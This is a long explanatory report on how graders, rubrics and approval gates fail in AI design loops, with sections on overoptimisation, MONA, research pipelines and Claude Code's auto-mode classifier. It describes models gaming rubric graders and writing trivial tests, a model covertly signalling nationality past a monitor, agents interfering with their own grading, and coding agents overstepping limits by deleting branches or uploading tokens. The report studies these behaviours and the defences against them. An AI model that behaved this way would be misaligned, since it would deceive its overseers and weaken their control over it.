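The model also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If they share a mistake, they can agree with each other and all be wrong. Evans found that scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued likely truth over novelty. A grader trained on their ratings would probably learn the same preferences, which would increase its agreement with them. Similarly, if two managers at the Denver clinic both overlooked the words "server time", a grader that approved the requirement would agree with both of them.

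Finding such errors requires evidence from outside the panel of judges, such as the results of carrying out the proposal. Cheng and colleagues found almost no correlation between reviewers' ratings of their language model designs and how well those designs performed once trained. Their reviewers were AI models, but the same check would work on people. This check is harder to apply to proposals that a gate rejects, because normally nobody builds them.

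## What happens when proposals are optimised against the grader

A grader that agrees well with people on ordinary proposals can still choose badly when a loop generates many proposals and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner is probably good, but the grader probably also overrates it. If the loop continues searching, the score may keep rising long after the design itself has stopped improving. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

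### Why the top score is too high

Suppose the true quality of a system's proposals has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the grader adds an independent error with the same distribution. Given two random proposals, this grader scores the better one higher 75% of the time, close to the 77% rate at which the safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed with each other.

Now the loop generates 100 proposals and keeps the top scorer. The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5. Its true quality is lower. When quality and error are both normal with mean 0, a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives

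expected true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

True quality and grading error both have a variance of 1, so half of the winner's score is error and its true quality is about 1.8. A perfect grader would have picked a proposal with a quality of about 2.5.

The grader is also least reliable among the top-scoring proposals, where the loop depends on it. When it compares the two highest-scoring proposals out of a set of 100, the one it ranks first is actually better only about 60% of the time.

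The next table shows what happens as the loop generates more proposals. The last column replaces the normal errors with heavy-tailed ones, which are usually modest but occasionally enormous. (They follow a Cauchy distribution, in which half of the errors lie between −1 and 1 and about one in 16 is larger than 10 in either direction.)

| Proposals generated | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true quality, normal errors | Winner's true quality, heavy-tailed errors |
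|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.006 |

If the grader's errors are normally distributed, generating more proposals always helps, although each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. If the errors are heavy-tailed, quality rises at first and then falls back to the average, because the grader ends up choosing the proposal with the largest error. The grader with heavy-tailed errors still puts 65% of random pairs in the right order, which is better than any AI model managed on *TASTE*, so a test on ordinary pairs would reveal little about how badly it picks the best of many proposals.

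In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result. If a grader's errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavy tails, the average quality of proposals scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all proposals as the threshold rises. If the tails are light enough, quality keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two openly available graders looked light-tailed, but they doubt that real graders' errors are independent of quality.

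In a design loop, a large grading error can come from a loophole. For example, Yin and colleagues found test graders that counted skipped tests as passes. Few proposals would trigger such a bug by accident, but a long search has many chances to find one that does. Capping the score limits the error, but a proposal that reaches the cap through a loophole can still win.

### From reward models to rubrics

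Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly. As they selected more strongly for those scores, the large model's scores for the answers first rose and then fell.

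When they picked the best of *n* answers, the large model's score followed the curve

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the system's usual output, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. For the best of 100 answers, *d* is 1.9, and for the best of 1,000 it is 2.4. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls. Independent normal errors cannot cause such a fall, as the table shows, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the smaller models' errors must have been of some other kind.

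Their study left open how the amount of human feedback affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and *K* is *d*², the amount of optimisation. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, searching harder brings no further gain and risks making things worse. More feedback raises this ceiling very slowly. Doubling it requires log *M* to quadruple, so by this rule a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

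Many graders now use a written rubric, and models can learn to exploit those too during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Scale AI trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions, using a second model to grade each answer against a rubric. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training.

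Mahmoud and colleagues tried two graders. Before training, the weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. The researchers then looked at the criteria that, according to this grader, the model had newly learned to satisfy in each stretch of training. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. A typical mistake was to credit an answer that contained only one of two required elements. With the stronger grader, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 21%.

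The stronger grader did not solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but also wordier, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. A rubric that lists the sections a design plan should contain could encourage padding in the same way.

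All the judges in this experiment were AI models, so it does not show how people would have rated the answers. The experiment also changed the model itself, whereas a loop that only revises one proposal cannot teach the model a trick to use on the next project. Overoptimisation may therefore be milder in such a loop.

### Ten rounds with an AI reviewer

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested a loop of that second kind on 984 papers submitted to a reviewing system for computational linguistics conferences. For ten rounds, an AI model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper and then edited it in response to its own review. In the main test, the instructions allowed only cosmetic edits.

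| Instructions to the editor | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, papers simply scored again | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| No explicit ban on deeper changes | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Any change that helps, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Cosmetic editing raised the scores of 36% of papers. However, the reviewer's scores vary from one run to the next, so 27% would have risen with no editing. The average gain was real but small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It was larger for papers the conferences had rejected, where scores rose for 42% and fell for 19%.

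Allowing the editor to invent evidence did not improve scores more than cosmetic editing did. The editor hardly ever invented any and mostly added to the descriptions of methods, so the result is weak evidence of how well fabricated findings would score.

Hatzel and colleagues could not establish whether the papers had really improved, because no person reviewed the edited versions. The cosmetic edits did not change the experiments, so any real improvement must have been in the presentation. Some edits reorganised the text, which could well have made it easier to follow.

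They also didn't check whether the gains would carry over to other AI reviewers or to people. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, provide some evidence on other AI reviewers. They had AI models rewrite 60 machine-learning papers once each, guided by an AI review. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points across two rewriting models and three reviewing models. For comparison, the original papers scored about 7 from GPT-5.1 and about 4 from human reviewers. This suggests that scores can rise even when the reviewing model didn't make the edits.

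Hatzel and colleagues object that the rewriting instructions in that experiment may have encouraged more than cosmetic changes. When they removed the parts most likely to do so, they found no clear gain (third row of the table). Deeper revisions may therefore explain some of the 0.45 points.

Gains in the grader's score are less likely to carry over to human readers. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The rewritten papers also became more alike. A design loop that revises every proposal to suit the same grader might lose variety in the same way.

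### Rewarding a step before its results are known

In a loop with several stages, an agent can also exploit a grader by preparing the ground at an early stage. It might write easy tests, for example, and then code that passes them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method from Google DeepMind that removes the incentive for such plans. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the method works as follows:

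1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a set of tests.
2. An overseer, which may be a person or a model, judges how useful that step is likely to be for the rest of the task. The overseer does not wait to see what happens.
3. Training rewards the step with this approval, plus any immediate result.
4. The agent takes its next step and receives a separate reward, which has no effect on how training treats the earlier one.

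Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and the rewards that follow it. Suppose an agent writes tests and then code, and the overseer checks whether the tests are correct but not how much they cover, so thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9. The agent's code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or 100% of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and the trivial ones with 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, which credits each step only with its own reward, both kinds earn 0.9, so the agent gains nothing by writing trivial tests, even though the overseer doesn't notice the difference in coverage.

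Farquhar and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to write correct but very simple tests. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA model earned lower rewards but wrote better code. The set-up was artificial in one respect, because the researchers told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer. Otherwise it was too good at the problems to show much improvement.

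In their second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's decisions became much less accurate. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as a model could without that information.

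An agent trained with MONA earns less measured reward almost by definition, and it won't learn a good strategy if the overseer cannot see in advance why the strategy is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder. People recognised it as brilliant only after the game. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures people could usually detect and correct.

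The method also does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the coding experiment, a model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The approval also must not depend on results, because when the researchers based it on how a frozen copy of the model decided each loan, the agent learned to signal nationality to the copy.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested whether a learned overseer can replace an ideal one, using a small grid game from the original study in which an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the original study, an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA and ideal approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's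 runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have had too little training.

MONA is a training method, but a loop can create the same incentive without training. If the loop turns five plans into finished code and keeps the one with the highest test score, it may select a plan that made the tests easy. Judging each plan on its merits before the code exists avoids this problem, but may reject a plan whose advantage only becomes clear later.

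### Defences against gaming

A developer can keep a second grader out of the search and use it only to check progress. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Dropout* while training a model on medical rubrics. The held-out grader's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept climbing to 72%, so someone watching only the training score would have had no reason to stop. The held-out grader cost about 20 times as much to run, so it could grade only occasional samples.

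A held-out grader stops being held out once the loop uses it to choose between proposals. It also needs different weaknesses from the first grader, and two AI models may share the same ones. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second grader. They measured how much a model's answers would change if it could see the rubric. Training had usually stopped improving the answers around when this difference stopped shrinking.

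Changing the grader during the search makes any single weakness less rewarding to exploit. Yang and colleagues randomly left out some of the rubric's criteria at each training step. On science questions, their largest model's held-out score fell 21.5 points from its peak when they used the full rubric and 16.4 points when they dropped about half the criteria. Dropping criteria cannot help with a fault that none of them mention. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training begins.

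Averaging several graders' scores helps if the graders make different mistakes. In the example with 100 proposals, averaging four graders with independent errors would raise the winner's true quality from 1.8 to 2.2. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the winner's true quality would rise only to about 2.0.

Developers can test a defence by deliberately planting a weakness in the grader. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built known biases into a grader to see when a model began to exploit them. A defence that misses a planted bias will probably miss natural ones, which are often subtler.

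Fixed checks on facts are harder to influence with good writing. A program that recomputes a table from the raw data gives the same answer however persuasive the text is, so it can catch invented results that a reviewer of the text alone would miss. Such checks would have been useful in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, where the number of false claims grew as the answers got longer. But they cover only what someone has thought to check, and proposals can be optimised against a narrow check too. The checks should run where the agent cannot reach them, because agents have interfered with their own grading, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

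Human audits are most useful for the highest-scoring proposals. In the example with normal errors, the grader would look unbiased in a random sample of proposals, because its errors average zero, even though it overrates the winner by about 1.8. If a person with perfect judgement picked the best of the ten highest scorers out of 100, the chosen proposal would have an average quality of about 2.4, close to the 2.5 that a perfect grader would achieve by choosing from all 100.

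Real auditors will do worse, especially with proposals polished over many rounds. They should first judge the proposal as a whole, without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reversed its preference when it put the rubric aside, and an auditor who works through the grader's criteria may approve the same padded plan.

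## How the number and position of gates affect the result

Most design loops have several gates, so a later gate may catch a fault that an earlier one missed. How much the extra gates help depends on whether they miss different faults. Suppose a loop has three gates, each of which would catch half of all faults on its own. If their misses are independent, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of faults survive. If all three miss the same faults, 50% survive, and the loop might as well have one gate. For gates with catch rates *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the share that survives under independence is

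(1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)…(1 − *c*ₙ).

If the misses overlap completely, the surviving share is whatever the best single gate misses.

False rejections also become more likely with more gates. If each gate wrongly rejects 2% of sound work, independently of the others, three gates stop about 6% of sound runs at least once, and 23 gates stop 1 − 0.98²³ = 37%. The loop can try again, but a person or a model then has to respond to a complaint about sound work. In Tanveer's experiment, a model sometimes responded by making a correct answer wrong.

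### Gates that miss the same faults

AI graders often make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of ρ, a panel of *n* judges is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine language models, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. By this formula, adding more judges of the same sort could never make it worth more than 1/0.39 = 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, even when their verdict was unanimous.

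The judges in these panels voted on whole sets of items, right and wrong. For gates, it is more useful to know how many faults two graders both miss. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false numbers in figures that an AI agent had extracted from company filings, then asked several models to find them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. Both models missed the same 45 (13%), compared with about 23 (7%) if their misses had been independent. Using both models would therefore let through 13% of the false numbers, compared with 24% for DeepSeek alone.

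A gate can also miss the same errors as the system it checks, as the clinic's tests did. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such errors can pass through a whole series of checks.

*When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from eight projects in which AI agents did research on chip-design software. One agent's program was supposed to optimise circuits for programmable chips. It passed hundreds of checks that its circuits worked, but it was recognising its inputs and returning good solutions from an archive. A test with inputs missing from the archive revealed this, and was more useful than all the other checks because it showed whether the program could optimise a new circuit.

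Too many checks can also take effort away from the work itself. In another of the projects, 4 of the 16 human interventions that Zhu and colleagues selected for analysis were attempts to cut back reviews and procedures. They also cite an experiment in which encouraging GPT-5.2 to write tests raised its output by about 20% without changing the number of tasks it solved, 359 out of 500.

### Early faults and late repairs

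The position of a gate affects how much work each repair takes. Suppose the clinic's AI system needs 5 minutes to write the requirements, 10 for the plan and 45 for the code and tests. If the manager notices "server time" at the first gate, the system redoes 5 minutes of work. At the second gate it redoes 15 minutes, and at the third it redoes 60. If nobody notices until the service is running, the service also wakes patients, and the clinic has to apologise to them.

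A mistaken rejection also wastes less time at an early gate, since rewriting sound requirements takes 5 minutes and rewriting sound code takes 45. The clinic can therefore be stricter about requirements than about code. But the loop still needs a check at the end, because the first gate can't catch faults introduced later, such as a coding mistake that sends every message twice.

Early faults may also become harder to recognise in later stages. Singh and Pawar followed their false numbers through a chain of four AI agents. The first extracted figures, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the fourth checked it for consistency without seeing the company's filings. GPT-4o, which also had no access to the filings, flagged 72% of the false numbers in the first agent's output and 51% in the final report. A program that compared the text with the correct values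 found 92% and 67% at the same two points.

In a separate experiment, they tried three arrangements of a similar number-checking program.

| Where the program checked | False numbers still in the final report | Reports with no false numbers left |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| After the last agent only | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| After each of the first three agents | 16.2% | 68.6% |

This comparison exaggerates the importance of position. The early gates passed corrections to the next agent, but the final check could only record what it found, so it could not improve the report. A final gate that could send the report back would probably have done much better, since the program in the other experiment still detected 67% of the false numbers at that point.

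The first gate alone caught 261 of the 346 false numbers, and all three together caught 266. The two later gates caught only 5 of the 85 that the first missed. All three used the same program and the same list of correct values, so they tended to fail on the same cases, such as a number written in different units.

Singh and Pawar advise adding the first gate before the others and consider the last one hard to justify, because it flagged only 10.7% of the false numbers. But only 24.6% of the false numbers were still in the text by then, so the last gate may have caught more than two-fifths of those. The experiment also favours the first gate because every false number entered just before it. If the report-writing agent had invented some of the numbers, only the last gate could have caught them.

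Catching a fault did not always repair it. In 87 of the 266 cases, the next agent removed the false number without adding the correct one.

### Seven arrangements of one pipeline

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares arrangements of gates in a system that writes research papers. The system's 23 stages take an idea through a literature search, hypotheses, experiments and writing. The paper tests the system on ten topics in seven modes, which differ in where experts give input. In CoPilot mode, they give input at six stages: literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design, analysis of results, the paper draft and the final quality check.

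A run is valid if it produces a usable paper, and a paper counts as accepted if it scores at least 5 out of 10. The acceptance percentages cover only valid runs, so the table also gives the number of accepted papers out of all ten topics.

| Mode | Stages with input | Valid runs | Mean quality | Accepted, share of valid runs | Accepted, of ten topics | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
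| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses, design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, design, quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 | 3 |
| CoPilot | All six of the above | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 | 8 |
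| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 | 23 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted input at a few important points beats both full autonomy and approval at every stage.

Early input mainly made experiments feasible. On one topic, it cut the design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, which the system could finish, and specified suitable statistical tests. Late input mainly made the reporting more honest, by matching each paper's conclusions to its measurements and stating its limits. Compared with no input, early input raised mean quality by 0.25 points, late input by 1.05, and the two together by 3.24. The two plausibly reinforce each other, because a careful write-up needs a working experiment to describe.

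User input at a late stage cannot rescue an experiment that produced no usable results. Of the 13 invalid runs across all modes, 11 failed at stage 17, where the system does not draft a paper without such results. The problems began earlier, with missing software, datasets that would not load and designs too large for the time limit. Stopping these runs at the gate was correct, but a check for software and data before the experiments started at stage 12 could have caught some of the problems sooner.

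### Eight identical results

One of the ten topics was how to choose between models when data is scarce. The usual method is cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data and tests a model on it. The system had to compare several ways of doing this.

With no input, the system planned to compare eight strategies, and all eight had exactly zero bias and zero variance. An automated checker flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The gate that checks a paper's numbers passed the paper because the zeros were in the experiment's logs. The final quality check scored the paper 4 out of 10, below the pass mark, but by then the system had finished both the experiment and the paper.

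In CoPilot mode, the system received expert instructions to check that the strategies gave different results, that the slowest one could finish within the time limit, and that the logs supported every claim in the paper. This run compared nine procedures, found real differences and scored 8.

The guidance clearly addressed the right problem, though the system may not have needed a person to find it. The checker had already flagged the symptom, but nobody had to respond to the warning, so it did not act as a gate. A rule that stopped the run at that warning might have been enough.

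### Removing the number check

The number-checking gate compares the numbers in the paper with a registry of values that the experiments produced. It rejects the paper if any number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match. Liu and colleagues removed this gate and other parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed, and ran each version without human input. They ran every topic three times and kept the best-scoring paper.

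Without the number-checking gate, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five. A manual audit found that three of those five contained values that appeared in no experimental record, which left two accepted papers without invented numbers, compared with three when the gate was working. The invented values had raised the quality scores, so a team that looked only at acceptance would have concluded that removing the gate was an improvement.

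Removing the AI agents that debate the hypotheses and the results lowered mean quality from 5.62 to 4.25, the largest drop from any single removal. Those debates occur at two of CoPilot's six stages, so automated criticism seems useful at those stages too.

### How firm the AutoResearchClaw result is

The samples are tiny. From the same ten topics, CoPilot produced seven accepted papers, Step-by-Step produced five, and Full-Auto produced two. The difference between CoPilot and Step-by-Step could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.65 by Fisher's exact test), and even the difference between CoPilot and Full-Auto has *p* = 0.07. This test ignores that the modes shared the same topics, but each mode had only one run per topic.

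The invalid runs in the table give an idea of how much luck was involved. Post-Experiment mode runs exactly like Full-Auto until the results are in, and most invalid runs failed because their experiments produced nothing usable. The two modes should therefore have had about the same number of invalid runs, but one had four and the other had two.

Leaving out invalid runs also favors CoPilot, which had two, over Step-by-Step, which had none. If invalid runs were given the lowest score, 1, CoPilot's mean would fall from 7.27 to 6.0 and its lead over Step-by-Step would fall from 2.1 points to 0.8. Post-Experiment's mean would be 3.4, the same as Full-Auto's.

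A larger comparison in the same study found a smaller benefit. AI reviewers graded the code, experiments and analysis for 25 topics on a scale from 0 to 1. CoPilot scored 0.65 and Full-Auto 0.60, and most of the gain came from better analysis of results. The reviewers did not grade the finished paper, where some of the guidance should have its effect.

The expert input came from a script, and it is unclear how much guidance each mode received. According to Liu and colleagues, every mode got the same input at the stages it covered. Step-by-Step covers all six of CoPilot's stages, so it should have received the same guidance plus 17 more interventions. Most of its interventions were bare approvals, which give the system no new information, so it is hard to see why they would make the papers worse. The suggested explanation is that these approvals add noise, but the difference could also be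 due to chance. CoPilot may also have received more guidance, since it could pause additional times when the system was uncertain.

The results table lists 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but the accompanying text gives 19 and 29. There is also no clear record of what the script entered in each mode, so the experiment can't separate the effect of gate position from the effect of giving useful guidance instead of just clicking.

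Unlike a script, real users can also get tired or misread a plan. They might do worse in Step-by-Step mode because of approval fatigue, or in CoPilot mode because they would have to think of the right advice themselves. A user reading the cross-validation plan for the first time might not think to ask whether all eight strategies could come out the same. *Agon* (2026) makes the related objection that scripted interventions at fixed stages are no substitute for a person who keeps challenging the work.

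Another weakness is that the scores of 4 and 8 in the cross-validation case came from the system's own final quality check, which is one of the stages where CoPilot receives input. *Agon* also cites a study in which AI reviewers scored AI-written papers much higher than human experts did.

Running the system several times may be an alternative to some of the gates. Full-Auto averaged 4.03 with one run per topic and 5.62 when Liu and colleagues kept the best of three, which is higher than the averages for Gate-Only and Step-by-Step. Each run cost $3 to $15 and took no human time. However, choosing the highest of three scores partly selects for lucky scoring, and only three of the ten papers passed, compared with five each for Gate-Only and Step-by-Step.

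### PaperClaw and the stalled run

A second research system gives less reason to expect a large gain from human input. *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PaperClaw, which turns an idea into hypotheses, tests them one at a time and writes a paper when it has enough evidence. It can run alone, or a user can step in at any point to revise a hypothesis or ask for a new draft.

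An AI judge scored one paper from an autonomous run and one from a guided run. Ye and colleagues describe the result as a tie at 7.0 out of 10, although their table lists 6.5 for the autonomous paper. Both papers got the same scores for soundness and experimental rigour, and the largest difference was in clarity (7.1 autonomous, 8.0 guided). The papers were on different topics, so a tie could hide a real benefit of guidance if the guided paper's topic was harder.

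Another autonomous run stalled after checking whether its experiment was feasible. Its draft contained no results and scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude from this that guidance mainly helps the weakest runs. That seems likely and fits the early repairs in AutoResearchClaw, but Ye and colleagues give no score for the stalled draft after a person had helped with it.

### Real users at two stages

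He et al. tested the position of gates with real people on everyday tasks. They randomly assigned each participant to edit the agent's plan, supervise its actions, do both or do neither. The next table shows the rate of correct outcomes for three of the six tasks and the average for all six.

| Task | Where the agent's fault arose | No involvement | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
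| Two currency exchanges | Plan | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan | Actions | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Weekday alarm | Usually no fault | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| All six tasks | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

User involvement helped only at the stage where the fault arose. The plan for the currency exchanges combined two transactions in one step, and the agent carried out only one of them, so supervising its actions came too late. The plan for the trip was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. On the alarm task, people who edited a correct plan often broke it. These effects nearly cancelled out, and the averages across all six tasks did not differ significantly.

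The agent used GPT-3.5, so current systems would make fewer of these mistakes. The study is still a useful corrective to AutoResearchClaw's script, because most participants who could fix the currency plan or the itinerary got the task wrong.

### A fair test

An experiment on gate position should start every version from the same point. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this once, with an AI agent that builds tests for other AI agents over ten rounds. A test is better the lower those agents score on it, provided that it passes five automated quality checks. After five rounds, one project had stalled, with the main model still scoring above 92. The researchers continued the project from that point twice, once without guidance and once with instructions to set longer tasks, use complete source files and grade how the repaired code behaves. The main model scored 64.2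 on the best version from the guided run, compared with 88.1 for the unguided run. A model that had played no part in the loop scored 48.8 and 83.8, respectively.

Both copies had the same topic, sources and history, so none of these can explain the gap. With only one pair of runs, luck in the later rounds could still explain it, but a larger study could repeat the method many times.

Li and colleagues also varied the content of the input while keeping its position the same. Before starting work on a test about replies to peer reviewers, the agent received either a one-sentence brief or a detailed specification with selected sources. The main model scored 84.4 on the test built from the brief and 43.5 on the one built from the specification. Two loops with a human gate in the same place can therefore produce very different results. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement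 came from the instructions and how much from the sources.

To separate the effect of position from the effect of content, researchers could give the same note at the design stage in one copy and at the draft stage in another. A third copy could pause at the same points for approval without comment, to show whether pausing alone helps or hurts. The copies should have equal expert time and computing, and the results should include every failed run. The judges should not know which copy each paper came from.

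Such a study would need far more than ten runs per arrangement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70% acceptance, researchers would need about 93 independent runs of each arrangement. Computing would cost $280 to $1,400 per arrangement at AutoResearchClaw's prices, so most of the expense would be the time of the experts who guide the runs and judge the papers.

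## Layered approval in coding agents

A coding agent can run hundreds of commands while carrying out one accepted plan, so approving every command takes far more of the user's time than approving the work after each stage. In spring 2026, the makers of two widely used agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, began letting users hand most of these decisions to a second AI model. In both products, fixed rules settle most actions and the model judges the rest. These checks control what the agent may do and don't assess the quality of the program it writes.

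### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) presents auto mode as a middle ground between approving every action by hand and turning off the checks. The company's own agents had deleted remote code branches after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a live database. In each case, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user intended.

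Auto mode applies its layers in order until one of them settles the matter:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and commands that the user has specifically pre-approved. Auto mode suspends pre-approvals broad enough to let any code run, such as one covering all Python commands.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
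3. A fast filter judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
4. If the filter blocks an action, the same model judges it again, this time reasoning step by step before it answers.
5. If the slower check also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the user.

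Because the last step lets the agent retry, a false rejection does little harm. Anthropic measured a false-rejection rate of 0.4%, so an agent that takes 1,000 sound actions would have about four of them blocked. If each block ended the session, long tasks would rarely finish. With retries, the agent usually finds another way to proceed. At that rate, an agent would take about 5,000 actions to reach the limit of twenty blocks through false rejections alone, so a session that reaches it much sooner probably has some other problem. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier, its name for the judging model, lacks information about their systems.

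### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could make a bad action sound authorised. For example, an agent might write that a branch is definitely its own or that the user has implicitly agreed to a deletion. A classifier that accepted such a claim would repeat the agent's mistake and add little protection.

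Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's actions, such as the contents of files and web pages, because they may contain text written to manipulate an AI model. A separate scanner checks those results before the agent receives them.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a test set of overreaching actions when it also received explanations and results. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

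With the chosen design, the classifier often can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. Anthropic has since added some facts that the software collects itself, so the classifier has more evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account. For example, before a command that might discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives a list of what is unsaved.

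### Misread consent

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real overreaching actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to the wrong place.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

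The fast filter would block about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions, and the slower check would release about 810 of those. But the slower check would also release some overreaching actions that the filter had correctly blocked. This raises the miss rate on overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%, so these releases account for about three-fifths of the final misses.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. When one user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or code change submitted for review), the classifier took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Users who read the prompt have an advantage here because they know what they meant. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto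 mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action, though its later experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people do.

The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so its 95% range is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because the actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

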